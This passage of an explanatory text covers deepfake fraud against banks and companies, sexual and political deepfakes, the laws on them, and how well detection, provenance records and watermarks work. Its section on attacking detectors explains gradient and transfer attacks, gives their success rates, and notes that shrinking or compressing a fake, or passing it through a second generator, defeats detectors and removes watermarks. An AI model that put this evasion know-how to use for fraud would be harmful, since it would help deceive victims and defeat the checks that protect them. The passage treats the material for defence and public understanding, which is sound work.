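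The prosecution said that he had "injected" false biometric data, and mentioned forged videos as well as photos. The quoted parts of the judgment refer only to manipulated images that the system received. This suggests an injection attack but doesn't establish how the images got in. The success rate is unknown because nobody has said how many applications the bank refused. The case shows that one person with no evident expertise could pass a large bank's check dozens of times, and that the bank noticed through a mismatch any employee could have seen.

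### Checking the camera

A bank can defend against injection by asking for evidence that a real camera took the picture. In device attestation, secure hardware in the phone signs a statement that the phone and the bank's app are unmodified, and the bank's server verifies the signature. Fraudsters can still point a genuine phone at a screen, but liveness checks are built to catch presentation attacks like this, so the two defences work better together. People who apply on a laptop or an old phone may be unable to provide the proof, so a bank that wants them as customers needs another way to accept them.

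NIST's 2025 guidelines added controls for injection attacks and forged media. Providers must:

- use technical controls that make it more likely that a genuine sensor produced the media, for example by detecting software that imitates a camera;
- analyse every submitted picture and video for signs of forgery;
- test their automated detectors on both forged and genuine media, and give the miss rates to client organisations that ask;
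- on live video calls with an employee, include unpredictable requests, such as moving an object between the camera and the face.

The guidelines recommend device attestation but don't require it. They limit the success rate of presentation attacks to 7% but set no limit for injection attacks. A provider could miss half of all injected fakes and still comply, as long as it had controls in place and documented the result. This is a weakness, but a fixed limit would be hard to define while nobody agrees on which fakes a fair test should include.

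In March 2026, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, published criteria for NIST's volume on identity checks. The criteria turn NIST's requirements into points that an assessor can check, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The rules don't bind a Dutch bank, though they may influence the companies that sell it software.

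### Reading the chip

Passports and many identity cards contain a chip that holds the portrait and personal details, digitally signed by the issuing government. A phone can read the chip by radio, and the bank can verify the signature. If anyone changes the portrait, the signature no longer matches. Many chips also contain a secret key that never leaves them, so a copy of the data on another chip fails verification.

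Checking the document's chip would probably have stopped the ABN AMRO fraud. Two of the man's methods changed the portrait on the document, and the signed portrait on a chip can't be changed without detection. His altered selfies could still have matched a genuine portrait, but he seems to have had only pictures of other people's documents, and a picture has no chip to read. If a thief had Anna's actual passport, though, the chip would confirm that it was hers, and the bank would have to detect the fake selfie to stop the fraud.

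### Asking for something other than a face

A bank customer can't keep their face or voice secret, or replace them after a leak. A second factor should therefore be something a recording doesn't reveal, such as a PIN or approval on a phone already registered with the bank.

A new customer has no PIN yet, so the bank has to use contact details that somebody else has confirmed. NIST describes sending a code of at least six digits to a validated address or phone number. The code is valid for up to 21 days if posted within the contiguous United States, and up to ten minutes if sent by phone. With posted codes, the would-be tenants in Amsterdam would have received letters about accounts they had never asked for. The drawback is a wait of several days, which many banks moved online to avoid. NIST also requires a notice after the account opens, which is less burdensome and at least lets the victim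 find out.

Banks can also compare applications with one another. NIST suggests checking whether many come from the same device, and permits searches of each new face against earlier ones. In the simple geometry above, two mixtures that combine one man's face with different victims' faces would have a similarity of about 0.5. Searching more faces requires a higher threshold, because every extra comparison is another chance of a false alarm. NIST allows a false alarm in at most one search in 1,000. In the made-up system, a search of 1,000 recent applications can meet that limit with a threshold of about 0.48 and would often link the two mixtures. A search of 100,000 customers needs a threshold of about 0.56 and would usually miss them.

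The bank would do better to search recent applications first. Anna's identical twin could still trigger an alert, so NIST forbids refusing anyone based on such a search until a person has reviewed the match.

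## Deepfakes used against people

Company finance departments face attacks like the call to Ben, in which a copy of Anna's voice asks him to let the plumber in. The fraudster only needs to convince one person who can order a payment, and does not have to fool any software.

### Arup, Hong Kong, 2024

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message that appeared to come from its UK-based chief financial officer. CNN reported from a police briefing that the message mentioned a secret transaction, which made him suspect phishing. He put his doubts aside after joining a video call with people who looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, and sent HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million, in 15 transfers. *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that he discovered the fraud by checking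 with the UK head office, and that about a week passed between the first contact and the company's investigation.

Hong Kong police told reporters that fraudsters had impersonated everyone on the call except the employee, according to the news site HKFP. The fraudsters had found video and audio of the executives on YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices. They recorded the clips in advance, so nobody on the screen responded to the employee.

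The evidence that the fraudsters used AI comes from the police, and Arup later confirmed that the voices and images were fake. The police had arrested nobody by early February and were still investigating in May. Neither the police nor Arup had announced by then that any money had been recovered.

### Fideuram, Italy, 2026

In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to be from Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. Then someone who sounded like a lawyer he knew, a senior partner at an international firm, phoned to confirm the request. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm gave him the account details. He told the finance department to make the transfers, and about €95 million left the bank within hours, mostly for China and Hong Kong.

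The story became public only in September, when the newspaper Corriere della Sera reported it. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed sources, who say the callers used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Fideuram and Intesa declined to comment. The use of AI is plausible, but a good human mimic could have made the same call. The firmest evidence concerns the money. In May a judge signed an order freezing €13 million in a Portuguese bank. The order names a foreign suspect, but the name may be false, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Truffa a Fideuram con un falso WhatsApp e una voce modificata*.

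Reuters gives about €53 million recovered and €36 million missing, which leaves €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. Gli Stati Generali's *Il falso WhatsApp di Messina, la voce clonata con l’AI* gives €59 million recovered, which would account for the full amount, but the two parts it lists, €40 million returned by a Chinese bank and the €13 million in Portugal, add up to only €53 million. L'Unione Sarda says that banks in China blocked "more than" €40 million, so the other €6 million may be there. The fraudsters turned the missing money into cryptocurrency.

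### The false Singapore government meeting, 2026

This fraud came to light on May 14, 2026, when the victim contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet, Singapore's most senior cabinet official. The steps below come mainly from the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026).

1. The victim, a businessman, received a WhatsApp message with the Secretary's profile photo, inviting him to a meeting with the prime minister.
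2. An email asked him for urgent funding to deal with the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. It came with a forged letter of guarantee, which bore the prime minister's signature and promised repayment within 15 business days.
3. He signed a non-disclosure agreement.
4. He joined a Zoom meeting that seemed to include the prime minister, the president and foreign officials. In the closing remarks, the false prime minister acknowledged his attendance.
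5. A man posing as a lawyer then persuaded him to pay, as The Independent Singapore's *Police uncover footage of AI-generated fake Zoom meeting scam impersonating PM Wong* reports. He sent at least S$4.9 million to a company's bank account in several transfers.

The police said that the fraudsters had fabricated the participants with "deepfake AI technology". The Singapore broadcaster CNA examined the police's full 19-minute recording for *Dissected* and found much less AI than the police's description suggests. At least seven segments were real, little-watched YouTube videos with new sound. One minister's clip came from a 2023 radio interview about housing. The longest segment showed Canada's foreign minister for more than seven minutes. It probably had its original sound too, because she had recently spoken about the Strait.

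A detection tool rated the replaced voices as probably manipulated, but CNA couldn't tell whether a program generated them or somebody recorded them and altered the sound. The part most likely to be AI-made video is a 15-second scene of two leaders sitting side by side. University researchers who examined it for CNA thought that AI had either joined separate pieces of real footage or generated a new video from them. AI use is likely, but most of what the victim saw was real footage of the people shown.

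The recording also had obvious faults. Lips didn't match speech, and the name under the main picture stayed "Lawrence Wong", the prime minister's name, while other people were talking. The police advisory didn't announce that any money had been recovered. Five days before the victim discovered the fraud, police had charged three people with SIM card offences linked to earlier, similar cases.

### Authority, urgency, secrecy and a false witness

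In each fraud, the request came from somebody the victim would hesitate to question, and one or more other impostors backed it up. The Arup employee saw familiar colleagues on the call, and the other two victims heard from a lawyer. At Fideuram and in Singapore, the request was urgent. The secrecy was clearest in Singapore, where the non-disclosure agreement gave the victim a reason not to ask anyone else.

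In November 2026, US prosecutors announced an indictment that describes the same method on a larger scale. They allege that three men and their accomplices stole about $129 million between 2024 and 2026. According to The Korea Times' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys* (2026), the group often wrote to accounting departments as the chief executive, then imitated the executive's voice or face on a call and passed the employee on to a fake lawyer. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) reports that one defendant had a handwritten script, "Lawyer Call", with lines to discourage employees from talking to colleagues. No court has tried these allegations yet.

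The second contact is persuasive because people count it as separate evidence. Suppose an employee thinks a request is equally likely to be genuine or false, and that a lawyer would confirm a genuine one 90% of the time. If the employee looks up the lawyer's number himself, the lawyer might wrongly confirm a false request 1% of the time, so a confirmation raises the odds that the request is genuine to 90 to 1. If the fraudster supplies the lawyer, a confirmation comes 90% of the time whether the request is genuine or false, so the odds stay even and the employee learns nothing from the call.

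Milan prosecutors are investigating two other frauds on banks that involved cloned voices, of about €24 million and €2 million, according to Il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche*. It is uncertain how often fraudsters use AI this way. Singapore recorded 1,504 scams in which government officials were impersonated in 2024 and 3,363 in 2025, but these counts include scams that didn't use AI. Help Net Security cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41% of company security chiefs reported a deepfake on an employee's audio call in the past year, though probably few of them had proof that the voice was synthetic.

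### Controls on payments

The most useful control is to contact the supposed sender through a number or address the company already has. Two of the three frauds ended when someone did this, but the money had already gone.

| Fraud | What exposed it | What would probably have stopped the first transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Arup | The employee checked with head office | The same check before paying |
| Fideuram | The bank's own monitoring | A call to Intesa's chief executive on a known number, or a hold on large payments to new accounts |
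| Singapore | The victim contacted the real official | The same contact before paying, through the government's published details |

The employee has to start a new call instead of replying to the message. The message to Fideuram's chairman seemed to come from the chief executive's number, so a reply in the same chat might have gone to the fraudsters.

Requiring two people to approve a payment helps only if the second person checks the request independently. At Fideuram, the chairman gave the instruction and the finance department carried it out, apparently trusting him as he had trusted the message. In the US case, IBTimes UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud* reports that in October 2024 the fraudsters allegedly deceived an employee of a New York investment bank into authorising about $2.8 million, but the bank's back office stopped the payment before it left.

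A delay gives these checks time to work. Fideuram's monitoring detected the transfers quickly, but only after the money had left the bank. If the bank had held the payments until somebody reviewed them, the same alarm could have saved the whole €95 million. A delay would also have helped the Singapore victim, who apparently paid without a finance department to check the payment. The police there advise people to set limits on online transfers, and say that officials never phone or email anyone to ask for a money transfer.

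Trying to spot a fake during the call is a weaker defence. A direct question would probably have exposed the recordings at Arup and in Singapore, but an impostor using a live face swap can answer. The US Justice Department alleges that managers at a telecommunications company's American subsidiary kept paying a departed employee's salary into their own account for almost five years. When the personnel department asked for a video call with him, the managers allegedly had an impostor take the call, using an AI program to appear with the man's face.

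After a fraudulent transfer, speed matters most in recovering the money. In April 2026 the head of a Singapore firm sent US$36.3 million over several days after a call from someone posing as the chairman, and only then checked with the real chairman. Fintech News Singapore reports that the authorities seized US$9.7 million and froze another US$11.1 million, about 57% of the total. In the same month a commodity trader sent US$6.6 million to a false supplier, discovered the mistake the next day and recovered everything. The second fraud involved an email address with two letters swapped rather than a deepfake. Requiring staff to confirm new bank details by phone covers both kinds of fraud.

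### Sexual imagery without consent

Many deepfakes harm the person they show instead of deceiving the viewer. In January 2024, users of the social network X spread AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift. One post drew more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours before X removed it. X then temporarily blocked searches for her name. People can humiliate the subject of such an image by sharing it even if they know it is fake, so better detection would do little to prevent this harm.

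Most victims are ordinary people. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. They found that 2.2% said somebody had made or shared such imagery of them, or threatened to, and 1.8% admitted doing one of these things themselves. Asking people directly works better than counting pictures on websites, because much of the material circulates in private chats. The survey misses victims who don't know the pictures exist. It may also include careless answers, which distort the results more when the true share is this small.

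### Political impersonation

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the call and said he wanted to warn people about AI. The US Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million because the calls displayed a false number. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

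The evidence on how common political deepfakes are is weaker than the survey on sexual imagery. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the main elections of 2024. The company has an interest in a low number, and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined cases from that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some were satire, and some came from campaigns that used AI openly. Because the study covers deepfakes that journalists noticed, it can't show how many voters encountered one.

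### Laws on making and removing deepfakes

Prosecutors can treat the use of a deepfake to impersonate a finance chief as ordinary fraud, and the US indictment relies on charges such as wire fraud and identity theft. Older laws cover sexual deepfakes less well, because the person who posts one may not steal anything.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, has two parts. The first makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate pictures of an identifiable person without consent, whether the pictures are real or AI-made. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for pictures of an adult and three for pictures of a child. This part took effect on signing. It does not cover someone who makes a picture of an adult without publishing it or threatening to.

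The second part has applied since May 19, 2026. Websites and apps that host users' posts must remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. X could have met the 48-hour deadline even with the Swift post, which drew 45 million views in the 17 hours it was up.

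The EU is also restricting the technology itself. An amendment to its AI Act entered into force on July 27, 2026, and bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A separate EU directive from 2024 requires member states to make it a crime to create sexual deepfakes and share them publicly without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until June 14, 2027 to comply, so until then victims' protection depends partly on where they live.

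## Detecting deepfakes and recording where media came from

NIST requires identity providers to analyse every submitted picture and video for signs of forgery, which assumes that software can find them. One approach looks for traces that a generator leaves in the media. Another records a file's origin at creation, so that nobody has to infer it later.

### What detectors learn from

A deepfake detector is a classifier with two labels, real and fake. Engineers train it much like the face classifier in Anna's lock, and it learns whatever features separate the real examples from the fake ones.

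Some researchers use only real photographs to train a detector to find the blended edge around a swapped face. They slightly alter a copy of a face and blend it back into the same picture, so that the edge is the only flaw. In *PairCLIP-SWA*, Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) call such edges arguably the trace least tied to any one generator. When they cropped their pictures again around the face, which can cut off the edge, accuracy fell by about 34 points to 56%. A video generated as a whole scene has no such edge.

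Detectors can also look for traces of the steps in which a generator enlarges an image. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 10, 14, 9, and the generator doubles its length by copying each value to give 10, 10, 14, 14, 9, 9. The differences between neighbours are 0, 4, 0, −5, 0, so every second one is zero, which would be very unusual in a photograph. Detectors can find such regularities in a picture's frequency spectrum, which measures how strongly brightness varies at each spacing. But shrinking the row to half its length by averaging pairs restores 10, 14, 9 and removes the pattern.

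A detector can check whether the mouth movements in a video match the speech. This works against lip-sync deepfakes, but a dubbed film has the same mismatch without any AI.

The newest detectors often start from a large model such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions from the web. The model turns a picture into a list of numbers, and engineers train a small classifier on those numbers, sometimes adjusting the large model too. These numbers work better on images from new generators than the cues older detectors used, but it is hard to know what the classifier relies on.

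### Why accuracy falls on new material

Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors on different kinds of fake face. Those trained on a single kind had an average AUC of 0.93 on new examples of that kind. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 60 detectors averaged 0.75 on a mixture of all kinds and 0.63 on a mixture from another data set.

Detector performance falls further on video from newer generators. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of people speaking in public and made 2,420 fakes with seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They wrote the prompts from the real clips so that both sets would show similar scenes. They tested nine published detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors' AUCs were 0.76 to 0.94 on other recent face fakes but 0.44 to 0.70 on the new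 clips. One detector had an AUC of 0.34 on clips from the four commercial generators, so it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real clips.

People watching the same clips without sound recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real ones, so they mistook 24.0% of the real clips for fakes. The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", goes a little too far, because people who couldn't tell at all would have called both kinds fake equally often.

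Ordinary image processing also weakens detectors. Miyachi and Uys tested a detector sold by their company, BitMind, on face swaps and reported an AUC of 0.94 on the original pictures, 0.86 after JPEG compression and 0.80 after shrinking. The AUC of an older detector trained on blending edges fell from 0.86 to 0.36 after shrinking.

The version of a detector that scores best in validation may not be the best one to release. Nakib and colleagues saved their model at several points in training and picked the version with the highest validation score, 98.4%. On separate test pictures, it was 88.9% accurate and rejected 21.1% of genuine photographs. Another version, made by averaging the weights from many points in training, was 94.8% accurate on the test pictures, although it had ranked last in validation.

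Regular retraining helps detectors recognize media from new generators. Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions of BitMind's detector on media from generators that the oldest version had never seen. Between the oldest and newest versions, AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.90 for images and from 0.86 to 0.94 for video. Buyers should therefore ask when the vendor last trained a detector, as well as how it scored.

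### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Most test collections contain fakes that researchers made themselves. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly AI-made during 2024. The material came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service, and covered 88 websites and 52 languages. Seven analysts traced items to their original sources where they could, looked for signs of AI and left out anything they couldn't settle. The team leader rechecked a tenth of the labels and disagreed with between 6.6% and 9% of them, mostly over whether an item was clear enough to label.

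On this material, the AUC of published open-source detectors was lower than in earlier tests by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A drop that large takes a detector from near-perfect scores to guessing. No open-source model had an AUC above 0.58 without further training.

Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies, under contracts that kept the results anonymous. The best image detector was 82% accurate, with an AUC of 0.90, and the best video AUC was 0.79. No model reached 90% accuracy, which the researchers thought achievable because their analysts rarely disagreed.

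Users tended to submit items that they couldn't judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder to judge than the average upload. The audio results may overstate the accuracy of commercial detectors, because when the analysts couldn't trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if they heard signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed. This rule left out fakes that most of those detectors missed.

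Better tuning closed most of the gap between open and commercial image detectors. The benchmark's designers had retrained three open models on 60% of its images, and the models scored between 61% and 69% accuracy on the rest. Always answering "fake" would have scored 61%. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) raised the accuracy of the simplest of the three, a single layer on top of a pretrained model, from 63% to 81%. It did this by adjusting the pretrained weights as well and choosing better settings, chiefly a lower learning rate that periodically resets.

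The students' model did about as well as the best commercial product, since a difference of one point on 789 test images could easily be chance. The comparison still favours the students' model, which had trained on images from the same year and sources as the test, while the companies had not seen any of the data. The result shows what can be built on a modest budget once somebody has collected and labelled current fakes, which is the expensive part.

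### Commercial comparisons and audits in 2026

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 systems on the same 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 of them fake. The systems were five commercial services, seven general chatbots that accept pictures, and 24 open-source detectors. The commercial services had the best typical results, followed by the chatbots, though the best open-source detector ranked images better than any chatbot.

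Always answering "fake" scores 79% on this set, so the researchers ranked systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient instead:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ),

where TP and TN count the fakes and real images that the system got right, FP counts real images it called fake, and FN counts fakes it missed. A perfect system scores 1 and one with no skill scores 0. If a detector catches 70 of the 79 fakes and clears 15 of the 21 real images, its accuracy is 85%, only six points above always answering "fake", but its MCC is 0.57.

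Some detectors ranked the images well but set the threshold between real and fake in the wrong place. A buyer could correct the threshold, but would need its own labelled examples. The test is also a weak measure of false alarms because it included only 21 real images, so each mistake on them moves the rate by almost five percentage points.

In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a benchmark a model could solve without any specialised design. They fitted a linear classifier to the outputs of large general-purpose models with frozen weights. This reached an AUC of 0.885 on a video benchmark, compared with 0.898 for the best specialised detector, and 0.80 compared with 0.83 on face images. Results varied between generators, from 0.63 to 1.00 in the video test. Fakes tended to be hardest to catch when the general model placed them closer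 to real examples than to the fakes used in training.

Pagon and colleagues conclude that high scores may reflect general knowledge of images and audio more than skill at detecting forgery. General features may instead be good evidence of forgery, and the result of Castaneda and colleagues on real-world images gives this some support. Either way, a detector's added complexity is not yet justified if it barely outperforms a linear detector.

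*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that a benchmark can be valid for what it measures and still not support the claim based on it. Much of the false Singapore meeting, for example, was real footage with new sound, so a detector that checked only the images could have correctly classified them as real while the victim was being deceived.

### Detecting synthetic speech

Researchers usually grade speech deepfake detectors by the equal error rate. They adjust the threshold until the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags, and report that share. With an equal error rate of 5%, the detector misses 5% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real recordings.

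Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, reanalysed tests of a leading detector on more than 160 speech synthesisers from 2019 to 2024, each paired with nine sets of genuine recordings. Errors were fairly low for synthesisers released up to 2022 and rose sharply for those from 2024. They were lowest when the genuine speech came from people reading aloud and highest when it came from meetings, interviews and social media, which are much closer to Ben's phone call.

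They explain this by the number of combinations a developer would have to record. For example, covering 10 microphones, 10 kinds of compression, 10 languages and 100 synthesisers takes 100,000 combinations, and one new kind of compression adds 10,000 more. No developer can record them all, and an attacker can look for the gaps. They also expect some error to remain always, because better synthesis and noisy phone lines make real and fake speech overlap. The overlap seems likely, but nobody yet knows how large it will be.

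A 2021 contest shows the same problem. The best team's error rate fell for 42 days while it tuned its system. On day 43 the organisers introduced new attacks and new compression, and the error rate jumped above its starting level.

Pagon and colleagues trained their simple classifier on speech from a 2019 collection, then tested it on speech from 84 more recent English synthesisers. It caught 89% of the fakes on average, but only 39% of those from the hardest synthesiser. The test contained no genuine speech, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate.

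*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) describes a public leaderboard run by the company Podonos. The October 2026 edition lists 28 speech deepfake detectors, 18 of them commercial entries from 16 vendors. The paper comes from Neural Defend, the vendor in first place. A bank would learn more from testing the leading products on recordings of its own calls than from the ranking.

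### Attacking the detector

The gradient attacks on image classifiers work on detectors as well. Let p be the probability the detector gives to "fake" and τ its threshold. The attacker looks for a small change to the picture that makes

m = ln( p / (1 − p) ) − ln( τ / (1 − τ) )

negative, at which point the detector answers "real". With τ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, m starts at about 2.2.

Mamede and colleagues used this method to study how attacks transfer from a substitute model to an unseen target. Their 60 detectors covered every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They altered 2,000 fake images against each detector in turn, with a budget of 8/255, and tested them on the other 59. They used AutoAttack, without the part whose loss needs at least three labels because a detector has only two, and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that averages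 over small rotations, shifts and noise.

| What the attacker has | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner, averaged | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's weights | 99.8% | 99.96% | – |
| One substitute, on average | 7.2% | 19.5% | – |
| Any substitute with a different design and training set | 29.7% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Any of the other 59 detectors | 91.9% | 90.0% | 96.4% |

The percentages are shares of the fakes that the target had caught before the attack. Sharing a network design with the target raised AutoAttack's success by 22 percentage points. For the other attack, shared pretraining added 21 points and shared training data added 19. Many developers start from the same public pretrained models, so an attacker may be able to guess which one the target uses.

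The last two rows are upper limits because they count a picture as a success if any altered version of it gets past the detector. The third row has at least 60 versions of each picture, and 60 independent attempts that each worked 1.7% of the time would already give a 64% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can submit one picture once should expect a success rate nearer the second row's. One who can upload pictures to the detector and read its answers could try the versions one by one, so the high figures are a good reason to limit queries.

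These were laboratory detectors with no defence against such attacks, and commercial products may behave differently. A fraudster may not need the method, because using a newer generator or shrinking the fake can defeat some detectors without any calculation.

### One million calls

Suppose a bank receives a million calls and 1,000 of them are deepfakes. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine calls:

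correct alerts: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900;

false alerts: 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950;

share of alerts that are correct: 900 / 50,850 ≈ 1.8%.

About 98 of every 100 flagged callers are honest customers. If an employee spends five minutes on each alert, the bank needs more than 4,200 hours to find 900 fakes, and it still misses 100. For half the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.09%.

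A stricter threshold doesn't solve this by itself. At a 1% false alarm rate, BitMind's video detector caught 24% of the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024. At those rates, the bank would get 10,230 alerts, of which 240 (2.3%) would be actual fakes.

The bank can reduce false alarms by checking only the calls where fraud is more likely. Suppose it runs the detector only when a caller asks to pay a new account, and that one in 20 of those calls is fake. Out of 2,000 such calls, the original detector flags 90 fakes and 95 honest customers, so almost half the alerts are correct. The bank can respond to an alert by calling the customer back on a known number, which delays an honest caller by a minute, whereas refusing the payment could make them lose a house purchase. Berisha and colleagues similarly advise using detectors to trigger further checks and never as the only basis for a high-stakes decision.

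### Signed records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for recording where a file came from. A camera or program records details such as which device made a picture and when, adds a hash of the picture, and signs the record. Anyone can then check who signed it and whether the picture has changed since.

A valid record proves that the holder of the signing key made this statement about this file, but not that the scene was real, because a camera will sign a photograph of a screen. The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without it, and a website may drop it when resizing an upload, so a missing record proves nothing about whether the file is genuine.

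Some commercial generators already attach these records, and BitMind checks them to confirm that fakes submitted for its training data came from the stated generator. The records would be of little help to Ben, because a phone call has no signed file to check.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal in the picture, sound or text itself. Google's SynthID, for example, adds one as the generator creates its output. In a much simpler scheme, the generator adds 1 to some brightness values and subtracts 1 from others, following a secret list of plus and minus signs. To check a picture, the owner of the list multiplies each value's deviation from its surroundings by the matching sign and adds up the results.

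Suppose the list covers 50,000 pixels and the deviations have a standard deviation of 20. In an unmarked picture the products mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 20 × √50,000, or about 4,470. In a marked picture the secret pattern adds 50,000 to the sum, or about 11 standard deviations, because small changes to many pixels add up as they do in an evasion attack.

Such a mark survives a screenshot better than a signed record does because it is part of the picture, but enough processing still wears it away. If compression leaves a fifth of the pattern's strength, the total falls to 2.2 standard deviations, and more than one unmarked picture in 100 would score that high by chance. Passing a picture through a second generator may remove the mark altogether.

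Finding the mark is good evidence that the file came from that company's generator, but its absence shows little because the maker may have used different software. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that marks and signed records offer no protection against generators that don't take part, or against unmarked material already in circulation. Three of the seven generators in Shykula's test were open-source models that people can run on their own computers, where nobody can make them keep a watermark switched on.

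### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, and makes some of this marking compulsory. The 2026 amendments gave generators already on the market until December 2 to comply with the marking rule, so that extra time has now run out, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains. Two duties bear directly on deepfakes:

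- Companies that provide systems for generating or altering sound, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial.
- Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, clearly and no later than when people first see or hear it.

The Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious, and requires people to be told when a system detects their emotions or sorts them by biometric features. Publishers must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

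The EU AI Act requires the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but doesn't prescribe one technique. A voluntary code of practice suggests methods, and companies that don't follow it must show that their own methods meet the requirement. Minor edits such as cropping and colour correction are exempt, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, an article on a legal news site. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

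Text is probably the hardest material to mark, because a reader can paste it elsewhere or rewrite it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic described in August how it would mark text from its Claude models.

Mondaq's *Is It A Bot?* explains that the disclosure duty applies to people who use AI in a professional capacity, so it doesn't cover someone who makes a deepfake of a neighbour for private reasons. The duty also covers companies outside the EU if they can foresee that people in the EU will see the result. Deepfakes made before August 2 need no label, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50*.

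The burglar who calls Ben will not disclose that Anna's voice is synthetic, even if the law requires it. If he uses a commercial voice service, the marking duty could still expose him, because the company has to add a watermark. But someone would have to check for it, and Ben's phone would need software that can read that company's watermark after the sound has passed through a phone line.
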